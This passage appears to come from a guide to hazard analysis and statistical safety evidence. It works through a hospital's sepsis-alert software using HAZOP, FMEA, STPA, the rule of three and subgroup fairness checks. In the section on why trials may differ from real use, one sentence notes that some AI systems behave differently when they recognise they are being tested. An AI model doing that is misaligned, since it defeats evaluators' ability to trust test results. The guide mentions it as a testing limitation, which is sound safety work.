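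Three further tools deal with ethical risks, including breaches of duty that injure no one. The first is BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots. Its 2016 edition lists about twenty ethical hazards under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, loss of trust, invasion of privacy and loss of employment. Although the list was written for robots, the hospital can use it as a set of prompts. "Deception", for instance, might lead someone to ask whether patients know that software helps decide who gets examined first. However, the list includes only hazards its writers thought of, and a tired committee can rush through it in an hour, which is probably what happened if nearly every item is marked "low" or "not applicable".

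IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international engineers' association, sets out a longer process that starts from values. The team describes how people will use the system, then asks those affected what they value and how the system might help or harm it. The questions cover good and bad consequences, people's duties to each other and the effect on their character. The team ranks the values and turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test. Suppose the hospital's patients highly value having their decisions respected, and some dying patients have refused further treatment. These patients may well develop sepsis, so the software will correctly flag them and nurses will keep coming to take blood. The team might then require the alert to show any refusal of treatment and not to repeat. Looking for errors would not have revealed this hazard, because the alerts are correct.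 The process fails when the values never become requirements, and a sign of this is a document full of words like "dignity" that changed nothing in the design.

Vallor's "ethical risk sweeping" is a regular meeting at which every member of the team must present some risks. In Vallor's example, a company holds sweeps at the proposal, prototype and trial stages and after release, and brings in outsiders for at least one of them. Everyone assumes that earlier sweeps missed something. A hospital could hold sweeps before signing the contract, before the first trial, before full use and after every major update. Vallor compares the practice to security testing, which companies do not regard as wasted when it finds nothing.

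In a sweep, the team considers risks one at a time, so Vallor adds a pre-mortem, in which the team imagines that the project has already failed ethically and works out why. A pre-mortem is better for finding disasters that build up from small failures. For example, a laboratory upgrade, a new nursing rota and a software update might each be harmless alone but dangerous if they happen in the same week. Vallor illustrates both tools with invented companies and gives no data on how many risks they find. A hospital should doubt its sweeps if they keep producing the same risks, or only risks that the team already knows how to fix.

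### Guide words

Once the team has a list of harms, it needs to find out what could cause them. Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for this purpose. They take each flow in a plant, such as coolant through a pipe, and combine its intended behaviour with guide words such as "no", "more" and "late". The words are deliberately simple and are meant to make people consider departures from the plan that they would otherwise skip.

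At the hospital, the intended behaviour is that an alert about the right patient reaches the right nurse in time.

| Guide word | Departure from the plan | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | A patient has sepsis and no alert arrives | The laboratory results never reached the record |
| Late | The alert arrives after the patient has collapsed | Blood results take four hours to appear |
| More | The ward gets more alerts than it can check | An update made the software more sensitive |
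| Other than | The alert names the wrong patient | A clerk merged two patients' records |

The failure in the last row harms two patients, since one gets unnecessary antibiotics and the other gets no treatment. Thomas and colleagues add a cause for the failure in the first row that few clinicians would think of. When the server is overloaded, alert software may silently skip some of its checks, and staff on the ward can't tell this apart from having no patients at risk.

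HAZOP works well on the flows into and out of closed software, because the hospital can describe what those flows should be. It does not work inside the software, because the hospital knows of no intended steps there and so cannot look for departures from them. It also tends to miss harms that occur when everything goes to plan, such as the repeated blood tests on dying patients. A team that enters "software error" as the cause in row after row has stopped thinking, and nobody can act on that entry.

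### Scoring the failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses scores to rank possible failures. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps. The team lists what each part of a system, or each step of a process, is supposed to do and how it could fail. It then scores the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause, and how hard the failure would be to detect, each from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deals with the failures that have the highest numbers first.

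For example, the software might miss sepsis because laboratory data are absent. The patient could die, so the team scores severity at 9. The laboratory link drops occasionally, so likelihood scores 4. The nurse's screen does not show that the software is working without blood results, so detection scores 8. The product is 9 × 4 × 8 = 288. If the hospital adds a clear "no laboratory data" warning, the detection score might fall to 3 and the product to 108.

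Anyone using a published form should check that a high score on its detection scale means the failure is hard to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe their scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, which would give the highest priority to the failures that are easiest to catch.

Even when the scales run the right way, multiplying the scores can mislead. The scores rank things without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose a likelihood of 4 means one patient in a thousand and a likelihood of 8 means one in twenty. The second is fifty times as common but counts only twice as much in the product. The product also treats the three scores as interchangeable. If severity is 4 and likelihood is 9, the result is still 288, although the row now describes a minor nuisance that happens very often.

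Scores are also easy to manipulate. If the hospital acts on everything above 200, a manager who doesn't want to pay for the warning can argue that nurses would usually notice missing results. Reducing the detection score from 8 to 5 brings the total down to 180, and the problem drops off the list. A cluster of totals just below the threshold is a sign of this. The separate columns are useful, but it is safer for the team to ignore the total and look first at every failure that could kill someone, whatever its other scores.

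### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf's more basic complaint is that FMEA is a hardware method that AI developers should not have borrowed. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, and engineers have measured how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning the same conditions will produce the same failure until someone changes the design. Treating them as random gives a meaningless failure rate and does not uncover the design problem. FMEA also concentrates on defects in single components, so it misses harms that come from how components interact.

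The hospital has failures of both kinds. The laboratory link drops out much as a hardware part would, and the IT department can count how often. But suppose the software relies heavily on fever, which steroids can suppress. It will then consistently miss sepsis in most patients who take steroids. A likelihood score of 4 makes little sense here, because the software is not failing occasionally. The number of patients on steroids who come in with sepsis does vary, but the hospital would have to know about the weakness before it could count them.

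Rismani and colleagues wrote before Khlaaf, but their study suggests a reply to her objection. The AI practitioners they interviewed valued FMEA mainly for its ordered questions about what could fail, what would follow, why it would happen and who would notice. None of these questions depends on failures being random. A team can also apply them to a process, such as the steps a nurse takes after an alert, which brings in some of the human side. Khlaaf accepts FMEA for hardware components, as part of a wider analysis of the whole system. Her objection therefore rules out the likelihood score for learned software and the use of FMEA alone, but not the worksheet itself.

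Khlaaf proposes starting from the operating domain and building on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. Each hazard gets a row recording what triggers it, the people and part of the system involved, any protected characteristic, such as race or disability, and the possible effects. One sample row describes a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups, so it may miss cancers on darker skin. Filling in these rows is a better way to find hazards than working from a list of components. Ranking the hazards remains difficult because the standard combines severity with frequency, and Khlaaf says that estimating frequency for AI is still an open problem.

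### Who controls whom

Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Accidents happen when people and machines do not keep a process within safe limits, which can happen even when nothing has broken. The team first identifies the possible losses and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives.

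The hospital's managers control staffing and ward rules, and get feedback from incident reports and complaints. The vendor controls the software through updates, and learns only what the hospital chooses to tell it. The software's alerts influence the nurse, who influences the doctor by calling or not calling. The doctor treats the patient and sees the test results.

Dobbe lists four things any controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening and a model of the process it controls. Checking the diagram against this list soon reveals gaps. For example, the nurse cannot observe whether the software has the laboratory results, so her model of what it is doing may be wrong.

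The team then takes each action in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The nurse does not examine a patient who looks ill, because no alert has come |
| Someone takes it in the wrong circumstances | The doctor gives antibiotics to a flagged patient who has no infection and turns out to be allergic |
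| The timing or order is wrong | The nurse reaches a patient with sepsis an hour late, after checking three false alarms |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Doctors continue the antibiotics for a week because nobody reviewed the alert that prompted them |

All four of these could happen even if the software works as the vendor promised, catching exactly 80% of cases and wrongly flagging exactly 15% of other patients. Managers could also act unsafely while it works as promised, by cutting back on routine checks because the software now monitors every patient. If nurses had been finding most of the 240 cases that the software misses, cutting back could cause more deaths than any fault in the code.

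The last stage is to ask why someone would take each unsafe action. A nurse might come to treat silence as a sign that all is well, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests that serious failures may be too rare to break such a habit, though it did not measure how common the habit is. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) gives other reasons people supervise automation badly, including fatigue from too many alarms and skills that fade without practice. Alert design can add to the problem. Thomas and colleagues describe a doctor who overlooks a warning about a dangerous drug interaction because it looks the same as the trivial ones.

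*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) restates each unsafe action as a requirement to prevent it, called a constraint, and matches each constraint with a technical or human controller to enforce it. For example, one constraint might be that nurses check every patient at the usual intervals, with or without an alert. The ward manager could enforce it by reviewing the charts each week. The team should then add the ward manager to the diagram and consider how that control could also fail.

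### How well STPA works on AI

STPA does not require access to the software's code, which makes it attractive to buyers of closed systems. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) applied it to two kinds of American system without having the operational software or its data, working mostly from manuals, patents, legal documents and published research.

One was a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs, which many states ask doctors and pharmacists to check. The state programmes that use it aim to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the score is designed to reduce diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescribed drugs. It could reduce diversion and still do harm if doctors turn away patients who then seek more dangerous drugs elsewhere. Jatho and colleagues note that opioid prescribing and diversion fell as states adopted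 these programmes, while overdose deaths rose. This trend is consistent with the hazard but does not establish it, because illegal fentanyl was spreading in the same years.

For the other system, police face recognition, they identified 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions. Some of those actions were the developers' own, since the diagram included developers as controllers too. For example, a developer's failure to define what would count as social or ethical success is an unsafe action that can contribute to a wrongful arrest warrant years later.

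Bloomfield and Rushby credit the study with finding previously unrecognised hazards in both cases. That is a little generous, because Jatho and colleagues say that others had already identified the mismatch in the drug score. They claim that STPA revealed it in the first steps, whereas the earlier discovery took a lot of research. But Jatho's team drew on published research about such scores, and no second team tried a different method for comparison. The study is good evidence that STPA can organise a search for social and ethical harms, but weaker evidence that it finds more of them than other methods would.

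Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the team. Theirs included an STPA expert and, for the drug score, a sociologist whose contribution they found valuable in both analyses. They found it easy to generate very long lists of hazards, and had to keep reminding themselves to go into only as much detail as they needed to control them. A buyer can therefore look for two warning signs. The first is an analysis by people who have never worked on the ward, which usually shows in vague entries about "user error". The second is a list of several hundred hazards that has produced no new requirements.

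To find out whether people in the industry would use such methods, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies whose jobs involve the social and ethical risks of AI. Each practitioner heard a five-minute introduction to each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for about ten minutes. The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. They also noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to account for how people interact with a system, and some doubted that a diagram of control loops could adequately represent society. Several struggled to see how either method would work on a general-purpose model with no defined use.

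The practitioners worried most about their employers, because product teams earn credit for launches and this kind of work can delay them. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These are first impressions from people who had never used the methods, so the study is better evidence of the obstacles to adopting them than of the results they produce. Some of the practitioners reasonably wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before they would explore it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) presents PHASE, a version of STPA meant to be easier for machine-learning practitioners to adopt. Its developers have taught it to graduate students and in workshops.

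Rismani and colleagues warn that hazard analysis might make software that guesses people's gender slightly safer, but it cannot settle whether anyone should build it. The same limit applies to every method described here, so the hospital has to decide separately whether it wants a sepsis alert or would do better to spend the money on nurses.

### Ranking the hazards and giving them owners

Likelihood is often the hardest thing to estimate. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that with some concerns, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". A single score conceals that uncertainty. The hospital can instead rank its hazards by the worst harm they could do and record what anyone actually knows about how often they occur:

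| Hazard | Worst harm | What the hospital knows about frequency | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory data are missing and no alert comes | Death | IT staff can count the gaps | Head of clinical IT |
| The software misses patients on steroids | Death | It can count these patients, but not yet the misses | Medical director |
| Nurses treat silence as reassurance | Death | Nothing yet | Chief nurse |
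| Flagged patients get antibiotics they do not need | Severe allergic reaction | At most 2,820 patients a year | Chief pharmacist |
| Dying patients get repeated tests they have refused | Distress, and disregard for their wishes | Staff can count the refusals | Head of palliative care |

The hospital should not rank a hazard lower just because nothing has happened yet. Until there is evidence that a potentially fatal hazard is rare, the hospital should plan as if it were not rare.

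Each hazard's owner needs to be one person with the authority to make changes. Without owners, the hospital may face what philosophers call a responsibility gap. After a death, the vendor can say that its software only advises and a clinician always decides, and the clinician can reply that nobody could have known why the software stayed silent. Douglas and colleagues link these gaps to developers' limited control over what a learned system does. Naming the owners in advance gives somebody the job of dealing with each hazard, though it does not make the software more predictable.

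Thomas and colleagues found that the veterans' hospitals lacked this. Three or four people managed thousands of alert rules, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the rules still worked or still matched medical guidelines. When a guideline changed, the clinicians who had asked for a rule might not remember that it depended on that guideline. Thomas and colleagues recommend giving the rules a formal owner, in a role that survives staff turnover and reorganisation. The hospital's table therefore lists owners by post rather than by name, so whoever takes over as chief nurse also takes over the hazard.

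## Deciding how much evidence is enough

One of the failures the hospital found was an alert that names the wrong patient. Someone now has to decide how rare that failure must be and what evidence would show it. Saying "the alerts are safe" doesn't help, because it doesn't tell anyone how many wrong names would make the statement false. A claim that people can test specifies which failure it concerns, how often that failure may happen, in which operating domain, and with what confidence. For example:

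*On this hospital's adult wards, with the current version of the software, at most 1 alert in 37,800 names the wrong patient (95% confidence).*

If each flagged patient produces one alert, the hospital gets about 3,780 alerts a year, so this limit allows one wrong name in ten years.

The right unit for a failure rate depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest a rate per hour for a system that controls something continuously, and a rate per demand for an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. Suppliers can also choose a unit that makes their system look safer. If the sepsis software monitors 20,000 patients a year and checks each one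 every hour for five days, it makes 2.4 million checks. Its 240 missed patients are then one per 10,000 checks, which sounds much better than missing one sepsis patient in five.

The confidence level is separate from the rate being claimed. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret 95% confidence as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. A hospital that relies on twenty such claims should expect about one of them to be false.

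### Who decides what is tolerable

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the combined operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even a system that just met this limit would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

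The obvious benchmark for self-driving cars is human drivers, who have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles in the United States. Bloomfield and Rushby think self-driving cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than that. A tenfold improvement may not be enough. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

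Choosing the limit is a social and political decision that should take account of who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the national safety regulator to publish how it makes such decisions. The hospital could ask a group that includes former sepsis patients and ward nurses to set the limit. The vendor can tell the group what is achievable, but it should not set the limit itself, because it gains from a loose one. The group should decide before anyone sees the test results, or the limit may drift towards whatever the software achieved.

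The group cannot use a formula to make some of its decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale, and that comparing many small harms with a rare disaster requires a value judgement. The hospital has to weigh as many as 2,820 unnecessary examinations a year against a few deaths from missed sepsis.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the software fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a run so long that software with that failure rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

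(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Equivalently, after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

To support a claim of less than one failure in a million demands with 95% confidence, testers need 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials, and if two occur, about 6.3 million. For one failure, the calculation starts with the number of failures expected at the claimed rate, *m* = *np*, where *n* is the number of trials and *p* is the claimed rate. The chance of seeing no more than one failure is about e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74.

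The testers should set their plan in advance. If they aim for 3 million trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 4.7 million, they give the software two chances to pass. Software that fails on average once in a million demands would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers fix the fault, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

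To support its claim about wrong names, the hospital would need about 113,400 correct alerts, which would take 30 years. The same ratio holds for any rare event, so showing that something happens less than once in ten years takes thirty years without it happening. Thirty hospitals could pool their records and finish in one year, but only if their patients, staff and computer systems were similar enough.

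Common failures are much easier to measure. The 1,200 sepsis patients seen in a year would be enough to check the vendor's 80% detection rate to within about two percentage points, provided doctors could establish who really had sepsis.

Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single copy running continuously. Bloomfield and Rushby give 115,000 years because they count only one billion hours, which would provide about 63% confidence if no failures occurred.

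### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

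Real cars will sometimes kill people, and measuring how often takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. If the cars killed people as often as human drivers do, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

They conclude that nobody can demonstrate this level of safety by test-driving alone before the cars go on sale. A commercial fleet of 2,500 cars, driving ten hours a day at the same speed, would cover 275 million miles much faster, in less than 15 months. But passengers and pedestrians would be exposed to the risk while it was still being measured.

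### Why longer testing is not the answer

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely a program is to keep running without failure when the only evidence is a past period without failures. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the program has an even chance of lasting as long again. Someone who wants even odds that it will run for another billion hours without failure would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

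Developers repair each fault they find and carry on testing, but the returns diminish. In test data from one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

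In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) estimated how long it would take to test and repair six experimental programs until each had a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even if every repair worked, finding just the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

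Their figures are for software that handles about ten inputs a second and is tested at normal speed. They accept that testing can work for a program that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly. The sepsis software may be like this, since the hospital could run years of old records through it in a few days. Someone would still have to decide whether each answer was right, and the records would reflect the patients and habits of earlier years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether it marks the answers correctly. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can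 collect about it.

### What evidence about the design can add

Regulators certify aircraft systems to one failure in a billion hours, and the safety record suggests that they are right to. They can do this because engineers first examine the design until they are confident that it contains few or no faults, and a feasible amount of testing then adds to that confidence.

In Bayesian inference, an assessor states how likely different failure rates seemed before the tests, which is called the prior, and then updates those probabilities using the test results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify so much detail. When the tests produce few failures or none, those details can determine the conclusion.

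Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level". The method then finds which of the complete priors that fit this statement gives the least favourable result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used it to recalculate the 275 million miles. Suppose that engineers are 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the other 10% covers the possibility that the car is only slightly worse than human drivers, because that would be the hardest to detect. The calculation then goes as follows:

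1. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1.
2. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by about 2.1.
3. The very safe car would have a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. The slightly unsafe car would have a 47% chance.
4. Since 99 divided by 47 is about 2.1, 69 million miles are enough.

By similar reasoning, Bloomfield and Rushby reach the rule of thumb that after *n* hours without failure, an assessor with good evidence about the design can expect another 10*n*. Without that evidence, the odds of another *n* are only even. An operator could therefore start with a small fleet, relying on a failure-free test of 10,000 hours for the first 100,000 hours of service, and expand it in the second year if the first passes without failure. The earliest users bear a higher estimated risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider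 acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible level. But the saving depends heavily on how high that confidence is. In this table, the first and last figures come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two apply their formula:

| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
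|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

With 50% prior confidence, the method requires almost as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated. Once people have died, it can require far more than the standard calculation. To show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 5 billion for the standard calculation.

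### Why opaque software weakens that evidence

An assessor of a learned system has to explain where the 90% prior came from. Nobody can get it by studying the design, as aviation engineers do, and the National Academies note that verification has to rely on testing instead. Bloomfield and Rushby say that black-box methods, such as random testing and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, give very low confidence. If the prior also comes from tests, the assessor must not count the same results again as new evidence.

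The supplier's track record could also support a prior. If all *n* of its earlier products succeeded and nobody knows anything else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which would be enough for the top row of the table. However, a "success" here is a product that met its very low failure limit, which only years of service could show, and a company selling a new kind of AI is unlikely to have ten. The new product would also have to resemble the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

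The best source of prior confidence may be a guard that engineers can check by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a simple subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop. This works only to the extent that the guard can recognise danger without relying on learned software.

Another option is to design the wider system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. In the early 1990s, guidelines for British nuclear power did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. By the rule of three, testers can support that figure with 30,000 trials without a failure. The hospital can do something similar by keeping its regular nursing checks, so that a patient's life never depends on an alert alone.

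Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that some practitioners they respect consider calculating probabilities for design faults a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. They reply that a calculation can show how little reason there is for confidence, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on the system. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification will probably not be practical in every case, but that where it is possible, a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

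### What breaks the calculation

The arithmetic is simple enough for a supplier to put in a sales brochure, so a buyer should know when it doesn't apply.

*The trials may be unlike real use.* The test cases have to be a random sample of the cases the system will meet in service. Learned software tends to do worse on rare cases, so its error rate rises wherever those cases are more common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at one that treats mostly veterans. A million trials without an error at the first hospital would be weak evidence of how well the system works at the second. Some AI systems also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

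Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then gets a software update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million. That is more than the car needed in the first place, because the original calculation started with strong evidence about the design, while the assessor now has only a weaker belief about how the two versions compare. A hospital whose vendor updates its software every month may never finish testing one version before the next arrives.

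*The trials may not be independent.* Suppose the sepsis software checks 100 patients 30 times each and makes no mistakes. Counting 3,000 trials gives an upper limit of one error in 1,000 checks. But if the software is right about a patient at nine o'clock, it will probably be right at ten too. If the 30 checks on each patient are always all right or all wrong, the hospital has only 100 trials, and the limit is about 3%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example in which the assessor has some doubt about independence. However small that doubt, the confidence that a clean record justifies in the worst case rises at first but eventually falls towards zero as the record grows, because even unreliable software can go a long time without failing if conditions stay easy.

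*The records may be wrong or too vague.* If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient recovers, the recovery doesn't show that the patient had sepsis. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with a car that brakes and has no accident, because it might have avoided one without braking. They also found that records which don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to overconfidence, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In one example, restoring 95% confidence after a single failure took about a thousand times as many further successes when the analysis distinguished the two types of error as when it didn't.

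*Some harms don't show up in any single event.* Suppose that 120 of the hospital's 1,200 sepsis patients speak little English, and that the software misses 30% of them but only 20% of everyone else. It misses 252 patients in total, or 21%, which is close to the rate the vendor promised. The unfairness appears only when someone compares the groups, and even a full year of patients would be barely enough to distinguish the difference from chance. For a language group with only 30 sepsis patients a year, it would take several years. The hospital therefore needs a separate claim about fairness, such as "the miss rate for patients who need an interpreter is at most three percentage points higher than for others", and someone has to decide whether three points is acceptable.

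### Near misses and other stand-ins

Deaths are rare, so a fleet can gather evidence faster by counting injuries or crashes, which are more common. Human drivers in the United States have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet could show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do after about 4 million miles without an injury. For crashes, it would need about 1.6 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock agree that a few million miles can produce acceptable evidence about injuries and crashes, at least for cars that have none. They also estimate that the true crash rate for human drivers is about twice the reported one, so a test fleet that records every bump will look worse than it is if it is compared with the reported rate.

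Inferring the death rate from the crash rate also requires assuming that the same proportion of crashes are fatal. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. Suppose a self-driving car crashes half as often per mile, mostly because it avoids slow bumps in car parks, but causes one death for every 50 crashes. It would cause 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, about 1.7 times the human rate, yet appear twice as safe if judged only by its crash rate.

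Developers also count disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning tests but not for supporting safety claims. Most of these occasions would never have led to a death. The number can also fall because drivers come to trust the car too much and take over less often.

A stand-in is more convincing when it is a known step in causing the harm. One cause of wrong names at the hospital is a clerk merging two patients' records. The IT department can count those merges, and if it halves them, it should halve the wrong names they cause. The count is not evidence about wrong names from other causes.

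Near misses are more useful for finding faults than for proving that failures are rare. Airlines report incidents that hurt nobody, and investigators treat them as possible precursors of a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing the faults behind these incidents makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. The hospital could likewise look for the fault and repair it whenever a nurse notices an alert with the wrong name on it. But if the number of reports falls by half, either the problem has become rarer or nurses are reporting it less often. To find out which, the hospital would have to check a random sample of alerts itself.

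## Testing opaque software from the outside

People who cannot look inside a system can still send it inputs and study its outputs. This shows how the system behaves on the cases they try, but doesn't directly show why it behaves that way or how it would behave on other cases. For the sepsis software, the hospital needs a test copy of the exact version it plans to use, because entering invented patients into the live system would send nurses to empty beds. It also needs old records, which it must replay in the order staff entered them. Otherwise the software might base its output on a doctor's order for antibiotics, and the test would credit it with a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

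The choice of test depends on what the hospital wants to know:

| Question | Test | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software work less well for some patients? | Results split by group | Many cases with known right answers |
| Does one fact about a patient change the result? | Paired test | Pairs of records that differ only in that fact |
| Do the outputs change as they should when the record changes? | Metamorphic test | A rule for how the output should change, but no right answers |
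| Does the software give the same answer every time? | Repeated trials | Many runs on the same record |
| Which situations make it fail? | Automated search | A fast test copy, and a measure of how close each case came to failing |

Splitting the results by group is a good place to start, because the hospital already has the records and can use the other tests to help explain what it finds.

### Results split by group

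The hospital runs last year's 1,200 sepsis cases through the test copy. The software catches 960 of them, the 80% the vendor promised. But it catches only 72 (60%) of the 120 patients who speak a minority language and need an interpreter, compared with 888 (82%) of the other 1,080. This gap of 22 percentage points is much wider than the ten points imagined in the earlier fairness example.

To see how much of the gap could be chance, the hospital can calculate a 95% interval for each rate. If the software catches a proportion *p* of *n* patients, the interval is roughly:

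*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 120, this gives an interval of about 51% to 69%, so the software very probably catches far fewer than 80% of these patients. If the hospital had looked at only a quarter's data and found 18 of 30 cases caught, the interval would have been about 42% to 78%, too wide to tell whether the software was almost as good as promised for this group or missed more than half of them. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients because of the square root.

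The same method gives a gap of 13 to 31 points between the two groups for the year. The hospital's draft fairness claim allowed three points, so the software clearly fails it.

Nurses would probably never notice the software's extra misses, because they are spread over a year and many wards. If it had caught 82% of the patients who need an interpreter, it would have missed about 21 of them instead of 48, a difference of 27. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger failure of this kind. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool, before anyone had independently evaluated it. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how often the software is right across a population.

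The hospital also has to choose what to compare, because fairness has several definitions. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, a 2026 paper, describes three. Demographic parity requires the software to flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to catch the same share of each group's real cases. Equalized odds requires both that and the same rate of false alarms in each group.

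Whether anyone notices the problem can depend on which fairness measure they use. Suppose that 2,000 of the hospital's 20,000 patients need an interpreter, and that the software wrongly flags 15% of the patients without sepsis in both groups. It would then flag 17.7% of patients who need an interpreter and 19.0% of the rest. Someone who checked only for demographic parity would see almost no difference. Equal opportunity is the more useful measure for sepsis because a missed case can be fatal.

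All these figures depend on knowing who really had sepsis. If doctors also tend to overlook sepsis in patients they cannot easily question, the records will leave out some cases. If doctors overlooked twenty cases that the software also missed, its true detection rate for this group would be 51% rather than 60%. Doctors could look for such cases by reviewing a random sample of charts from patients with no sepsis diagnosis, with extra charts from those who needed an interpreter.

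Splitting results into too many groups can also produce false alarms. If the hospital compares 20 groups and the software works equally well for all of them, there is roughly a 64% chance that at least one will look different at the 95% level. The hospital should choose its main groups in advance, using the list of people who could be harmed, and check any surprising result on new patients.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

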